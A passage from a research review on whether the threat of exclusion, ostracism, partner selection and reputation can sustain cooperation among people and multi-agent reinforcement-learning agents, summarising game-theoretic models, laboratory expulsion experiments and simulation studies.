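In that case, the sanctions have to deter the operator. At the higher levels of sanction, Johnson's protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it. The protocol also quarantines agents whose errors look random, assuming they are broken rather than hostile, which should reduce mistaken punishments. But an operator can always register a new agent, and Johnson notes that agents, unlike human contributors, lose little when an identity is banned. Whether any of this works is an open question, because Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never used the sanctions.

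### Why a group would carry out its threat

The cooperation condition assumes that free-riders are excluded once detected. But if members have to do the excluding themselves, they may prefer not to. Expelling a free-rider can leave more for everyone else, as in the public goods game described earlier. However, in a group that does better the more people work together, it also loses the group a potential contributor.

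*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) introduces the difficulty with a parable. A tribe hunts together, and each hunter's share of meat grows with the number of hunters. The elders decree that anyone who stays away from the hunt must go into the wilderness. Uurguu stays at home anyway. He argues that the tribe should overlook his absence, because he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow and everyone will eat better if he does. The tribe expels him at once, to his astonishment.

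To explain why the tribe might be acting rationally, they analyse a game with a known number of rounds. Each round begins with a vote, in which a single "blackball" excludes a member for that round. The remaining members then cooperate or defect. A member who cooperates loses X, and an outcast loses Y, a larger amount. If everyone defects, each member gets the same payoff, however many members there are.

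A known last round normally prevents cooperation between selfish players. Everyone will defect in that round, so nobody gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show how last-round defection can instead support cooperation when a group can expel members. An extra member is worth nothing in a round where everyone defects, so the group loses nothing by expelling someone just before it. This makes the threat of expulsion credible, which keeps players cooperating in the next-to-last round.

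In earlier rounds, expelling someone does hurt the group. The players follow a strategy called Banishment, in which they blackball anyone who defected, anyone who blackballed without cause, and anyone who failed to blackball a person who deserved it. A member who spares Uurguu shares the extra meat with the whole tribe, but only that member is blackballed for leniency. If the players don't discount the future much, everyone cooperates until the last round.

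This solution is fragile. Just before the last round, members are indifferent about whether to expel a defector. Even a tiny fee for voting would stop them, and the threats in earlier rounds would then fail too. Even a tiny profit from expulsion would lead them to expel people who had done nothing wrong. There is also a second equilibrium, in which everybody defects and nobody expels anybody. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add "a little morality", a slight pleasure in blackballing wrongdoers. This makes the cooperative outcome the only equilibrium, and it can outweigh a small voting fee.

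Developers could avoid the problem by letting software do the excluding, as in Johnson's protocol, so that no agent has to be willing to do it. If they leave the decision to the agents, they should ask whether those agents have anything that works like a little morality.

### Ostracism can enforce bad customs

The same reasoning applies whether or not the enforced behaviour is good. In an example from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six players choose between a customary action and a desirable one in each of two rounds. Each player gets 25 in a round if all six follow custom, and 100 if all six do the desirable thing. A player who breaks with custom while the others keep to it gets 40. Without ostracism, everyone does the desirable thing in both rounds and earns 200.

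If players can ostracise one another between the rounds, and an ostracised player loses 150, one possible equilibrium is that everyone follows custom in the first round and ostracises anyone who doesn't. A player who conforms gets 25 and then 100, while one who breaks with custom gets 40 and then loses 150. So every player conforms, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that refusing to hire Black workers, or fighting duels over slights, could persist for the same reason. They concede that many theorists would expect players who can talk to one another to settle on the better equilibrium.

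A serious limitation of the hopeful argument is that the threat of exclusion pushes an agent towards whatever the other agents reward with continued membership, whether that is honest work or keeping quiet about a fraud. Human groups have used ostracism against strike-breakers and whistle-blowers, as Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero note in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (2005). The people an AI system is supposed to serve may well be outside the group that decides whether to exclude it.

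### Expulsion in the laboratory

Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed their experiment so that the threat of expulsion should fail if all the players were selfish. Sixteen Brown University students at a time played a public goods game for 15 periods. Each began a period with 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar put in the common fund paid 20 cents to each of the 16. Each player earned 32 dollars in a period if everyone gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything. After every period but the last, the players saw what each of the others had given, identified by fixed code letters, and could vote to expel. A player who received at least half the votes spent the rest of the game in a second group, where she received only 5 dollars per period. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a fee of 25 experimental cents.

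A fee like that breaks Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's equilibrium. Selfish players who knew one another to be selfish would never pay it after period 14, so they would have nothing to fear in period 14, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

When players could not expel one another, their average contributions fell from 67% of what they had to 8%. When the same players could expel one another, contributions rose from 83% to 98% by period 12. Other groups played twice with expulsion, and their contributions reached 100% in periods 10 to 13 of the second game. Average earnings were also higher with expulsion, even counting the expelled players.

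The groups expelled only one to five players per game on average, depending on the treatment, and each was the lowest contributor or was expelled together with the lowest. About 18% of the votes went against people who had given more than average, but there were never enough of these to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which individuals could fine one another, where between a fifth and a third of the punishment fell on the highest contributors. Requiring half the group to agree kept private grudges from leading to expulsions. Votes that fell short also served as warnings, since players who received them usually gave more in the next period.

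The cooperation condition helps explain why the threat was so strong. A player gained 8 dollars by keeping her 10 while everyone else gave, but expulsion cost her about 27 dollars for each remaining period. At the start of the game, a 2% chance of expulsion would have been enough to make giving worthwhile, provided the others kept giving. In period 15, players no longer faced expulsion, which fits the last-period collapse mentioned earlier.

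Cinyabuguma and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that fear of expulsion had motivated most of the earlier giving. They also suspect that the threat kept trust from developing. In other experiments, where players had talked beforehand or cooperative players had ended up together, contributions rose about as high but fell much less at the end. Those experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But players who went straight into a second game with expulsion started it by giving 95%, even though they had just seen cooperation collapse. They seem to have cooperated when the threat was present and stopped when it was gone, as we would expect from learned avoidance in someone who knows the rules.

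The players weren't calculating very precisely, however. A player who expected nobody to give in period 15 would lose only about 5 dollars by being expelled after period 14, less than the 8 dollars she could gain by giving nothing. Yet in the sessions that used expulsion throughout, contributions in period 14 were still 90% or more.

A group of six loses proportionally more than a group of 16 when it expels a member. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 students in Bonn, using groups of six, so each permanent expulsion removed a sixth of the original group's potential contributions. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens per period and sat out the rest of the game. The groups expelled 33 people over ten periods, 16 of them in the first two. Those who remained gave more than 80% of their tokens after the first few periods. The average was still around 70% when expelled players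 were counted as giving nothing, whereas contributions fell sharply in the game without expulsion. The net benefit over the whole game was only weakly significant, and here too cooperation faded as the end approached.

In both experiments the threat of expulsion ended when the game did, so it isn't obvious which of the two caused the collapse. *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2015) separated them. Six workers chose how hard to work, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the least productive worker determined the team's output. Some managers could fire workers in any of the 30 rounds, some never, and some only during a probation period covering a worker's first five rounds. In the second half of the game, average effort was about 7 where firing was always possible, just under 4 with probation, and between 2 and 3 where firing was never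 possible. Workers who survived probation cut their effort at once, by 1.1 points on average, or by 1.8 when managers saw only a noisy measure of productivity. They still had many rounds left, so the end of the game can't explain the drop.

The drop is more striking because slacking left a worker worse off if the others kept working. A worker who did one point less than the rest saved 10 but lost 20 because output fell. So the game isn't strictly a social dilemma, and the threat of firing may have helped mainly by assuring each worker that the others would work hard.

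Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues found that when managers could always fire, effort was just as high whether or not luck affected productivity. Managers tolerated lower productivity before firing someone when luck played a part, but they still fired more often, on 32% of occasions instead of 21%. So the threat of exclusion can remain effective despite some wrongful exclusions, at least when those in charge allow for bad luck.

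### Whether people choose to live under the threat

In all the earlier experiments, the researchers imposed the threat of exclusion. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2020) let groups of five decide whether to have it. Before each of four phases, members voted on whether to play an ordinary public goods game or one in which a majority could exclude a member until the end of the phase. Most people opposed exclusion at first, but the share of groups that adopted it rose from 30% in the first phase to 96% in the last. In other groups, where adopting it cut everyone's starting money by a fifth, the share rose from 4% to 52%.

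People who had earned a lot without the threat of exclusion were less likely to vote for it, as one would expect if they judged it by results. Contributions were higher under exclusion, partly because groups removed low contributors and partly because high contributors kept giving. Whether the group chose the rule or the computer imposed it made little difference, which is mildly encouraging for developers who would have to impose it on their agents. Dannenberg and colleagues also found that people who voted for exclusion gave more than those who voted against it, but only when the rule was in force.

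## Reinforcement learners that choose partners or sanction each other

The people in these experiments understood the rules and had a lifetime's experience of being left out. A reinforcement learner that starts from random behaviour has no such knowledge or experience, and it hasn't been trained on text about exclusion. If it comes to cooperate when others can exclude it, it must have learned to do so from its rewards. Such agents are therefore a clean test of the second step of the hopeful argument, that an agent can learn that its conduct brings exclusion.

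### Agents that removed their rivals

In the study that introduced sequential social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues trained agents in two simulated worlds. In *Gathering*, two players collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, which removes a rival from the game for a set time after two hits. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples, so the researchers treated frequent firing as defection.

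After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more where apples grew back slowly and where a rival stayed away longer. These differences appeared early, and when further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose. In *Wolfpack*, two wolves hunt a single prey, and when one catches it, both earn a reward if the other is nearby. Agents hunted together more often when the shared reward was larger and when they could receive it from farther away.

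In Gathering, excluding another player is itself the defection. A player is removed by other players because it competes for apples, not because it has done anything wrong, so it can't learn to stay in the game by behaving well. A longer exclusion is a stronger deterrent in the cooperation condition, but in Gathering it gives the agent that imposes it a larger benefit, and agents learned to exclude others more often when exclusions lasted longer.

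### From exploitation to tit-for-tat

Anastassacos and colleagues made exclusion depend on conduct by letting agents choose partners based on past moves. Each round has a selection phase, in which agents pick partners, and a playing phase, in which each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once and each player sees only its partner's latest move.

Each agent has two small neural networks, one for selecting partners and one for playing. Both learn by *Q-learning*, in which the network estimates how much discounted reward will follow from each available action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it acts at random 5% of the time when playing and 10% of the time when selecting, to keep exploring the alternatives. Agents get no reward for selecting a partner or being popular, only the payoffs from the games, with a discount rate of 0.99.

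An agent that knows only its partner's latest move can follow just four playing strategies. It can always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's latest move (*tit-for-tat*) or do the opposite of it. When the researchers paired agents at random as a control, the agents quickly learned to defect and went on defecting to the end. When agents could select partners, training went through four phases:

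1. Agents learned to defect. They had not yet learned to select partners well, so a good record brought no reward.
2. From about episode 2,500, agents got better at finding partners who had just cooperated, and they exploited them. Mutual defection fell steeply and exploitation rose.
3. From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against exploiters, and exploitation fell steeply. Mutual cooperation rose steadily from about episode 7,500 and became the most common outcome at about episode 10,000. By then, 90% of selected partners had cooperated in their previous game.
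4. After about 15,000 episodes, cooperation was stable and most agents played something like tit-for-tat.

For thousands of episodes, the information that later supported cooperation helped defectors find victims. This eventually changed because cooperators played more games than defectors, which gave them more chances to earn, and because random exploration produced enough rewarding encounters for agents to learn the value of cooperating with some partners and retaliating against others. If developers had stopped training at episode 4,000, they would have concluded that partner selection encourages exploitation.

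The effect of exclusion on the final cooperation is hard to isolate because unpopular agents could still start games of their own. Retaliation made those games less rewarding for defectors, who usually earned 1 point instead of 4 against a tit-for-tat player. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the defectors' low rewards to exclusion, retaliation, and the cooperators' success in finding one another.

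Some agents were also wrongly excluded for punishing defectors. A tit-for-tat player that punished a defector had "defect" as its latest move, so others were less likely to select it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this exclusion, benefited from the punishment others carried out, and earned the most, even though cooperation depended on the agents that punished defectors.

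The result also depended on how much the agents explored by making random moves. With more exploration, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, they did not reach a cooperative outcome even in twice as many episodes.

### Learning when to leave

Agents in that simulation could see everyone's latest move and choose any partner. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave their agents much less freedom. Twenty agents played in pairs for 20 rounds per episode. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one agent defected, it got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Before each round, an agent saw its current partner's latest move and decided whether to stay. If either agent wanted to leave, both went into a pool, where the computer paired agents at random.

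The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes. Over the next 2,500, they learned when to leave a partner. Many stayed with cooperators and left defectors, a rule called *Out-for-Tat*, while others stayed with any partner. Cooperation spread only after that and overtook mutual defection around episode 20,000. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the share levelled off at around 85%. Agents that were always paired at random learned to defect.

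It makes sense that agents learned to leave defectors before they learned to cooperate. Staying with a cooperator is always a good idea and leaving a defector has no downside, whether the agent itself cooperates or defects. Cooperating benefits an agent only once enough other agents have learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators.

Being left can be a punishment even though the deserted agent has a new partner by the next round, because the pool presumably fills with defectors as cooperators settle into lasting pairs. A defector's outside option therefore gets worse as the rest of the population becomes more cooperative. Not every departure was a sanction, though. In the run that Leung and Turrini examined most closely, agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave in the later stages.

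Agents in this study also explored less as they became more certain which action was better, and this helped cooperative pairs stay together. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperation might not stabilise if agents kept making random choices at a fixed rate.

Some agents never learn to leave any of their partners. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024), Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini studied the effects of this loyalty in a network of 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. The agents learned from their rewards only whether to keep or cut a link. To choose their moves, they tended to copy neighbours who were earning more.

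The outcome depended on how often agents reconsidered their links compared with how often they copied moves. When they reconsidered links often enough, the whole population ended up cooperating and almost every agent followed Out-for-Tat. When they did so too rarely, defection spread, and some agents that had learned to leave defectors went back to staying with everyone. Leaving has little benefit in a population of defectors, because an agent that leaves one will probably end up with another.

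In further runs, the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat on all agents from the start. Cooperation then fell when agents changed links very often, because cooperators had cut every link to the defectors and left some of them in isolated pairs. The rules did not let an agent cut its last link, so the defectors in each pair could play only with each other and had no cooperators to copy. Complete exclusion contained the defectors but also kept them from reforming. Developers who permanently ban an AI agent may face the same trade-off if they hope it will learn from others.

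This study only loosely supports the second step, because no agent learned from its own experience that defecting loses partners. Leung and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder to sustain if agents also learn their moves, since a defector in a network can exploit many neighbours at once.

In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), agents did learn both. The simulation placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours, and two neighbours played only if both wanted to. An agent refused by all its neighbours earned nothing that round, so exclusion was more complete than in the other simulations. Agents earned 1 point for mutual cooperation, b points for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

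Raising the temptation to defect, b, from 1.20 to 1.26 (5%) cut the share of agents that ended up cooperating from 98.7% to 29.4%. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds kept up their cooperation, but cooperation among agents that saw only the latest round fell from 64% to 19%.

The training signal gave these agents information that independent agents would lack. It compared each agent's payoff with the average payoff of all agents in the population that had made the opposite move. An agent could therefore learn that defecting led to low payoffs without defecting itself.

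### Why a population needs variety

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) mathematically derives a condition for cooperation to emerge. Simulations can show that cooperation sometimes emerges, but not exactly what it requires. The paper's agents learn by *policy gradient*, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. Each agent is a single adjustable number, its probability of cooperating, so it can't remember a partner's moves or retaliate.

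An agent in this model receives b points if its partner cooperates and c points if the agent itself defects. Anastassacos and colleagues set b to 3 and c to 1. Suppose an episode has two rounds and agents must follow Out-for-Tat, under which a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each agent draws a new partner at random.

Let m be the average probability of cooperating in the population. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability m. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. A partner who has just cooperated is likely to be more cooperative than average, so this agent can expect cooperation in the second round with probability m + V, where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating.

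Cooperating in the first round therefore brings an extra b · V in the second, and costs c. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing, because the episode is over. Training makes agents more cooperative only if

b · V > 2c

If all the agents are alike, V is 0, and no benefit is large enough. An agent that loses its partner gets another just like the last one, so exclusion does it no harm. The same problem kept agents linked to defectors in the network study. The threat of exclusion can't create cooperation in a uniformly uncooperative population, however reliably agents carry it out.

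Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, V can't exceed 1/4. By this formula, b must be more than eight times c, though Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement of more than four times c. In the game that Anastassacos and colleagues used, b is only three times c, so two rounds could never be enough. Longer episodes relax the requirement, because a cooperative pair has more time to benefit from staying together.

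Oddly, the reverse rule, where pairs stay together only when both defected, works just as well over two rounds. Defectors who meet stay paired with each other, while an agent that cooperates always gets a new partner. The population becomes more cooperative under either rule if the condition holds, but never fully cooperative. If pairs always stay together or always separate, everyone ends up defecting.

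The analysis helps answer whether losing a good partner is enough by itself to make agents cooperate, which the simulations left open. These agents can't retaliate, so only the effect of their moves on their future partners can make them cooperate. Losing a good partner can therefore be enough, at least when designers impose the rule for leaving. Russell and colleagues, citing their own *Defection at First Sight* (2026), report that agents can also learn such a rule with no prior information about a new partner.

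Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, explain why it can make sense to treat strangers badly. In their model, two players follow a sequence of moves and restart it as soon as their moves differ. The population evolves as players imitate strategies with higher payoffs, not by reinforcement learning. If players are patient, cooperation is stable only when the sequence opens with enough rounds of mutual defection, which the researchers call a "hazing period". Without it, a player could defect and restart without losing anything.

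With payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the hazing must last at least two rounds, because a defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each round of hazing it has to repeat. Hazing serves the same purpose as the dues that Friedman and Resnick proposed for newcomers with no record. In simulations, populations were more likely to settle on long hazing periods than on the shortest one that would work, so they lost some of the benefit of cooperating.

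### When names help defectors

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found that cooperation can decrease when agents can recognise one another, even though a permanent name ties an agent to its past behaviour. They trained 32 agents that selected partners as in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues. Agents saw the others' last one, five or ten moves, and in half of the settings they also saw a number identifying each agent.

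When agents did not see identities, the length of the record of past moves made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation. When they saw identities and only one past move, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of games early on, then fell to about 20% and kept declining. When they saw identities and five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation ended above 50%, not significantly different from the results without identities.

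Son and colleagues explain the failure by how much each type of agent has to learn. An agent that can't identify its partners learns one general response to anyone who has just defected, while an agent that can identify them may learn a separate response to each partner. A cooperator, which many agents select, then has to learn to retaliate against every defector individually. Hardly any agent selects a defector, and this exclusion simplifies its learning problem, because it plays only the games it starts and just has to learn to exploit one victim.

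Without identities, agents that saw one move reached a high level of cooperation within about 50,000 rounds, but agents that saw five or ten moves took about 100,000. A defector that sees only one move can't tell an agent that always cooperates from one that retaliates. A longer record includes some of the retaliator's defections, so defectors can avoid retaliators and exploit unconditional cooperators.

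The payoffs in this study also show that exclusion isn't always a loss. Each player loses 0.2 points when both defect, and an exploited player loses 0.3, but an agent that doesn't play loses nothing. An agent chosen only by defectors would be better off if they ignored it. So the first step of the hopeful argument, that exclusion harms the agent, can be false at the start of training, when most potential partners defect.

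An agent's name helps only if other agents can connect it with a useful record of its conduct. Learned reputation rules, which determine whether that conduct counts as good or bad, raise further problems.

### Which norms do sanctions teach?

Agents can also punish one another without leaving a partner. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared populations with different combinations of punishment and partner selection. With direct punishment alone, cooperation fluctuated late in training, as temporary increases were followed by more free-riding. Populations that could also select partners cooperated more, and their agents came to prefer partners who cooperated and punished justly. This avoids a problem with selecting partners only by their latest move, which drove agents away from those who had punished a defector.

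Agents learned more slowly when they could both select partners and punish on behalf of others. The researchers suggest that this combination is more complex to learn and leads to more mistakes along the way.

In all of these studies, the researchers had a clear idea of good conduct, and the payoffs gave agents a reason to prefer cooperative partners. Sanctions can also enforce useless rules. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents to forage for berries. One kind was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so agents had trouble linking it to the berries. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo, meaning that other agents punished any agent that did so.

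The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This pointless rule improved the agents' overall rewards because it gave them more practice at enforcing rules, and agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce. The study is encouraging about the second step, since a prompt sanction can teach an agent about a consequence it would struggle to discover on its own. It is less encouraging about what agents learn, because sanctions teach them to avoid a harmless berry just as well as a poisonous one.

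*A Learning Agent that Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents designed to learn whatever norms their group enforces. Each agent observes all the sanctions in the population and uses them to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents also have a built-in incentive to punish what the group disapproves of. Norms emerged in these populations, and under some conditions they helped the agents solve collective action problems.

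Such an agent learns what its group punishes, whether or not it is harmful. If early sanctions happen to fall on a harmless act, the classifier will learn to label that act as disapproved, and the agent will then punish it too. The bad customs described by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen could arise this way among learning agents, without any of them working out that conformity is in its interest.

Both studies concern punishment in general, not exclusion in particular. But exclusion also signals that the group found some behaviour unacceptable, and an agent that learns from it has no independent way to tell whether the group was right.

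### What these agents have learned to avoid

The controls with random pairing provide the best evidence here that agents learn to avoid exclusion. The same learners, with the same payoffs, cooperated when partners could choose or leave them and defected when pairing was random. They had no human examples to imitate and earned no reward for cooperation itself. Trial and error alone can therefore teach agents to act in ways that attract or keep partners.

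This avoidance is very limited, however. The agents in the simulation by Anastassacos and colleagues receive no input that shows whether partners can choose, so if a trained population kept cooperating for a while after researchers switched it to random pairing, that would not be evidence of a general aversion.

A better test would give agents an input showing whether partners can choose, and train them on episodes where partners can and episodes where they can't. If agents still cooperated when the input showed that partners couldn't choose, even after long experience of gaining nothing by it, they would show something closer to a general aversion. Ordinary reinforcement learning should work against that, since defecting would earn them more.

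Nothing in these results suggests an emotion-like state. In Leung and Turrini's simulation, an agent learns only eight numbers, one for each of two actions in four situations, which is too few to represent a concept of rejection. Such an agent also can't fear losing a partner as distinct from hoping to keep one, because it compares expected total rewards, and a lost partner and a missed opportunity lower the total in the same way.

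## Reputation and gossip among artificial agents

Leung and Turrini's agents could leave a defecting partner, but only after it had defected against them. In a large population, a defector could cheat one new partner after another for a long time. Reputation makes this harder, because an agent can refuse a partner it has never met based on what others report. A defector can then lose many partners, instead of one, after a single defection.

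### The parts of a reputation system

Any reputation system needs a record of what agents did, a rule for judging those acts, and a rule for acting on the judgement. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains how these fit together in the *donor game*. Players meet in random pairs, and one player, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. If the two never meet again, the recipient can't repay the donor, so the donor gains only if others later help it because it helped someone now. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. The recipient has no move to make, so refusing to help it is equivalent to refusing to interact with it.

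The simplest judging rule is *image scoring*, under which a player's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Donors then help anyone whose score is above some threshold. Refusing everyone doesn't pay in such a population as long as

q · b > c

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. This q does the same job as the detection probability in the cooperation condition. If help costs 1 and is worth 5, donors need to know the score more than one time in five.

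Image scoring has a flaw: it penalizes donors for refusing to help bad players. Suppose Bo has turned away everyone who needed him, and Ana is now his donor. The system depends on people refusing players like Bo, but if Ana does, her score falls just as if she had turned away someone deserving, and the next donor may refuse her. She would do better to give up 1 to help Bo and keep a good reputation, which is worth 5 the next time she needs help. If everyone reasons like Ana, everyone helps Bo, and he has no reason to change. The tit-for-tat players described earlier had the same problem when others avoided them for having punished a defector.

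The remedy is to judge a donor partly by whom it refused. In models where a reputation is simply good or bad, eight judging rules can keep cooperation stable, and under all of them a good player who refuses a bad one stays good. But these rules need a longer record, because observers can't judge Ana for refusing Bo without knowing whether Bo had good reasons for his own refusals. If two observers disagree about Bo, they will probably disagree about Ana too.

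### Reputation as part of the reward

Researchers often add reputation to a learning agent's reward, so a bad reputation lowers the reward directly, whether or not anyone shuns the agent. Such experiments can show what a concern for reputation does, but they can't show that the threat of exclusion creates that concern. Testing that requires an experiment in which reputation affects an agent's reward only through the interactions the agent loses.

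Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had people and reinforcement learners play the same video game, *Clean Up*. Five players collect apples in an orchard, but the apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Anyone can clean the river, but they miss out on apples while they do. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own contribution.

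The 120 human participants played seven episodes in each condition. They cleaned significantly more when they were identifiable, and earned more as a result. The learning agents, 120 for each condition, showed the same difference. Both people and agents shared the work by taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to discover, because apples reliably become scarce soon after a cleaner returns to the orchard.

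The agents cared about their reputation because the researchers had made it part of their reward:

reward = apples − α · max(m − c, 0) − β · max(c − m, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and m is the group's average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the agents received a very noisy version of the contribution figures.

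Nobody in Clean Up can exclude anyone. The agents therefore have, by design, something like a general aversion to low standing rather than to exclusion. Human players cleaned more when they were observed, even though their group could not expel them. Players could fine one another, so some people may have been avoiding fines, while others may have disliked looking selfish.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied how far opinions need to spread. Each agent judges the agents it can see by fixed rules, then averages its opinions with those of every agent within a certain distance. That distance can be zero, which keeps opinions private, or large enough to cover the whole population. The gossip network changes constantly as agents move or change groups. An agent's reputation is the average of the population's recent opinions of it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The training adds this number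 to the agent's reward.

In one test, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, with new groups every round. Agents without reputation always defected, while agents with it cooperated in about 95% of rounds, regardless of how far gossip spread. The payoffs explain most of this difference. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 points a round plus a reputation bonus that approaches 1, while an agent that always defects earns 3 points minus a penalty that approaches 1. Cooperation therefore earns close to 3 points a round and defection close to 2, even if nobody treats the defector differently. The agents also could not single out a defector, because each chose one move for its whole group.

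Exclusion was possible in the second test, *Harvest*, where ten agents collect apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. As in Gathering, an agent can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. The judging rules count taking one of the last two apples in view as bad, and standing next to such an apple without taking it as good. They also count firing at an agent in good standing as bad, but not firing at one in bad standing. This solves Ana's problem by treating some exclusions as justified. Average returns rose above 110 with reputation, but without it they peaked near 67 and fell to about 50 as the agents picked the patches bare.

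When gossip reached everyone, returns were highest and agents aimed the beam most consistently at those with bad reputations, but incomes were also less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation couldn't escape it anywhere, so it was repeatedly excluded and struggled to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gains without the extra inequality. Because a bad reputation both reduced the reward directly and attracted the beam, the experiment can't separate the effect of exclusion from that of the direct penalty.

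Reputation can also change how an agent learns. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Agents made more random moves when their reputations were worse than their neighbours' and fewer when they were better. Under the paper's formula, with a baseline of 2%, an agent with the worst possible reputation among neighbours with the best would move randomly about 39% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the opposite situation. Tying random moves to reputation increased cooperation, apparently because agents with bad reputations sometimes tried cooperating and so improved their reputations, while those with good reputations rarely defected by accident. Cooperation rose further when agents with bad reputations gained extra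 reputation for cooperating and those with good reputations lost extra for defecting.

In most of these runs, reputation was also part of the reward, but the exploration effect remained when the researchers removed it from the reward. Some of the increase may just be due to random moves, half of which are cooperative. No agent in these runs lost a partner because of its reputation, so the effect has nothing to do with exclusion.

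In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reputation to set how much an agent's reward depends on its neighbours' payoffs. An agent surrounded by disreputable neighbours learns from its own payoff. As the neighbours' reputations improve, their average payoff makes up more of its reward, until its own payoff no longer counts. The population could reach full cooperation when the temptation to defect was at most 0.42 on the model's scale. Above that, cooperation collapsed abruptly, and at 0.47 some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none. These agents cooperate because the designers tied their rewards to their neighbours' payoffs, rather than because they have something to fear.

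### Learning to judge from the game alone

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, an algorithm through which agents learn how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, starting at 0. One neural network blends the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network. A second chooses whether to help the current partner, and a third revises the agent's opinion of that partner based on their last two encounters. The payoff from the game is the only reward used to train the three networks, so a good reputation is valuable only if it changes how others behave.

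The clearest evidence that losing interactions puts pressure on agents comes from tests that placed a single COOPER agent among agents following fixed rules. In one test, the fixed-rule agents helped only partners whose reputation exceeded 0.5. A group of only these agents never helps anyone, because every agent starts with a reputation of 0. The COOPER agent learned to help often enough to pass the threshold. Its good opinion of the agents that then helped it spread through gossip, until those agents began helping one another.

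In a mixed population, the COOPER agent helped slightly less when its partner was one of two agents that helped everybody regardless of reputation. It still helped them most of the time, and Song and colleagues explain that mistreating them would have damaged its name with the rest. This is how an agent with learned avoidance should behave. (In these tests, training also pulled the agent's opinions towards those of its neighbours, but it did not reward a good reputation.)

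The results are harder to interpret when all the agents learn together. Ten agents with a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5 reached a cooperation rate of about 73% in a network with a few well-connected hubs. Without gossip the rate dropped, and without direct experience cooperation never emerged, since the gossip then had no connection to anyone's conduct. With the same amount of training, the rate was 40% for 30 agents and 34% for 60, possibly because news has to pass through more agents in a larger network. Cooperation also reached only 38% when all opinions began at 1 instead of 0.

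These agents also learned a strange rule for judging each other. When every agent could gossip with every other, an agent's opinion of its partner fell by about 1 after the agent helped that partner and rose by about 1 after it refused to help. Agents helped partners they rated above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two agents that start at 0 therefore help each other, lower their opinions to −1, refuse each other, raise their opinions back to 0, and begin again. These opinions look more like a record of whose turn it is than a judgement of character.

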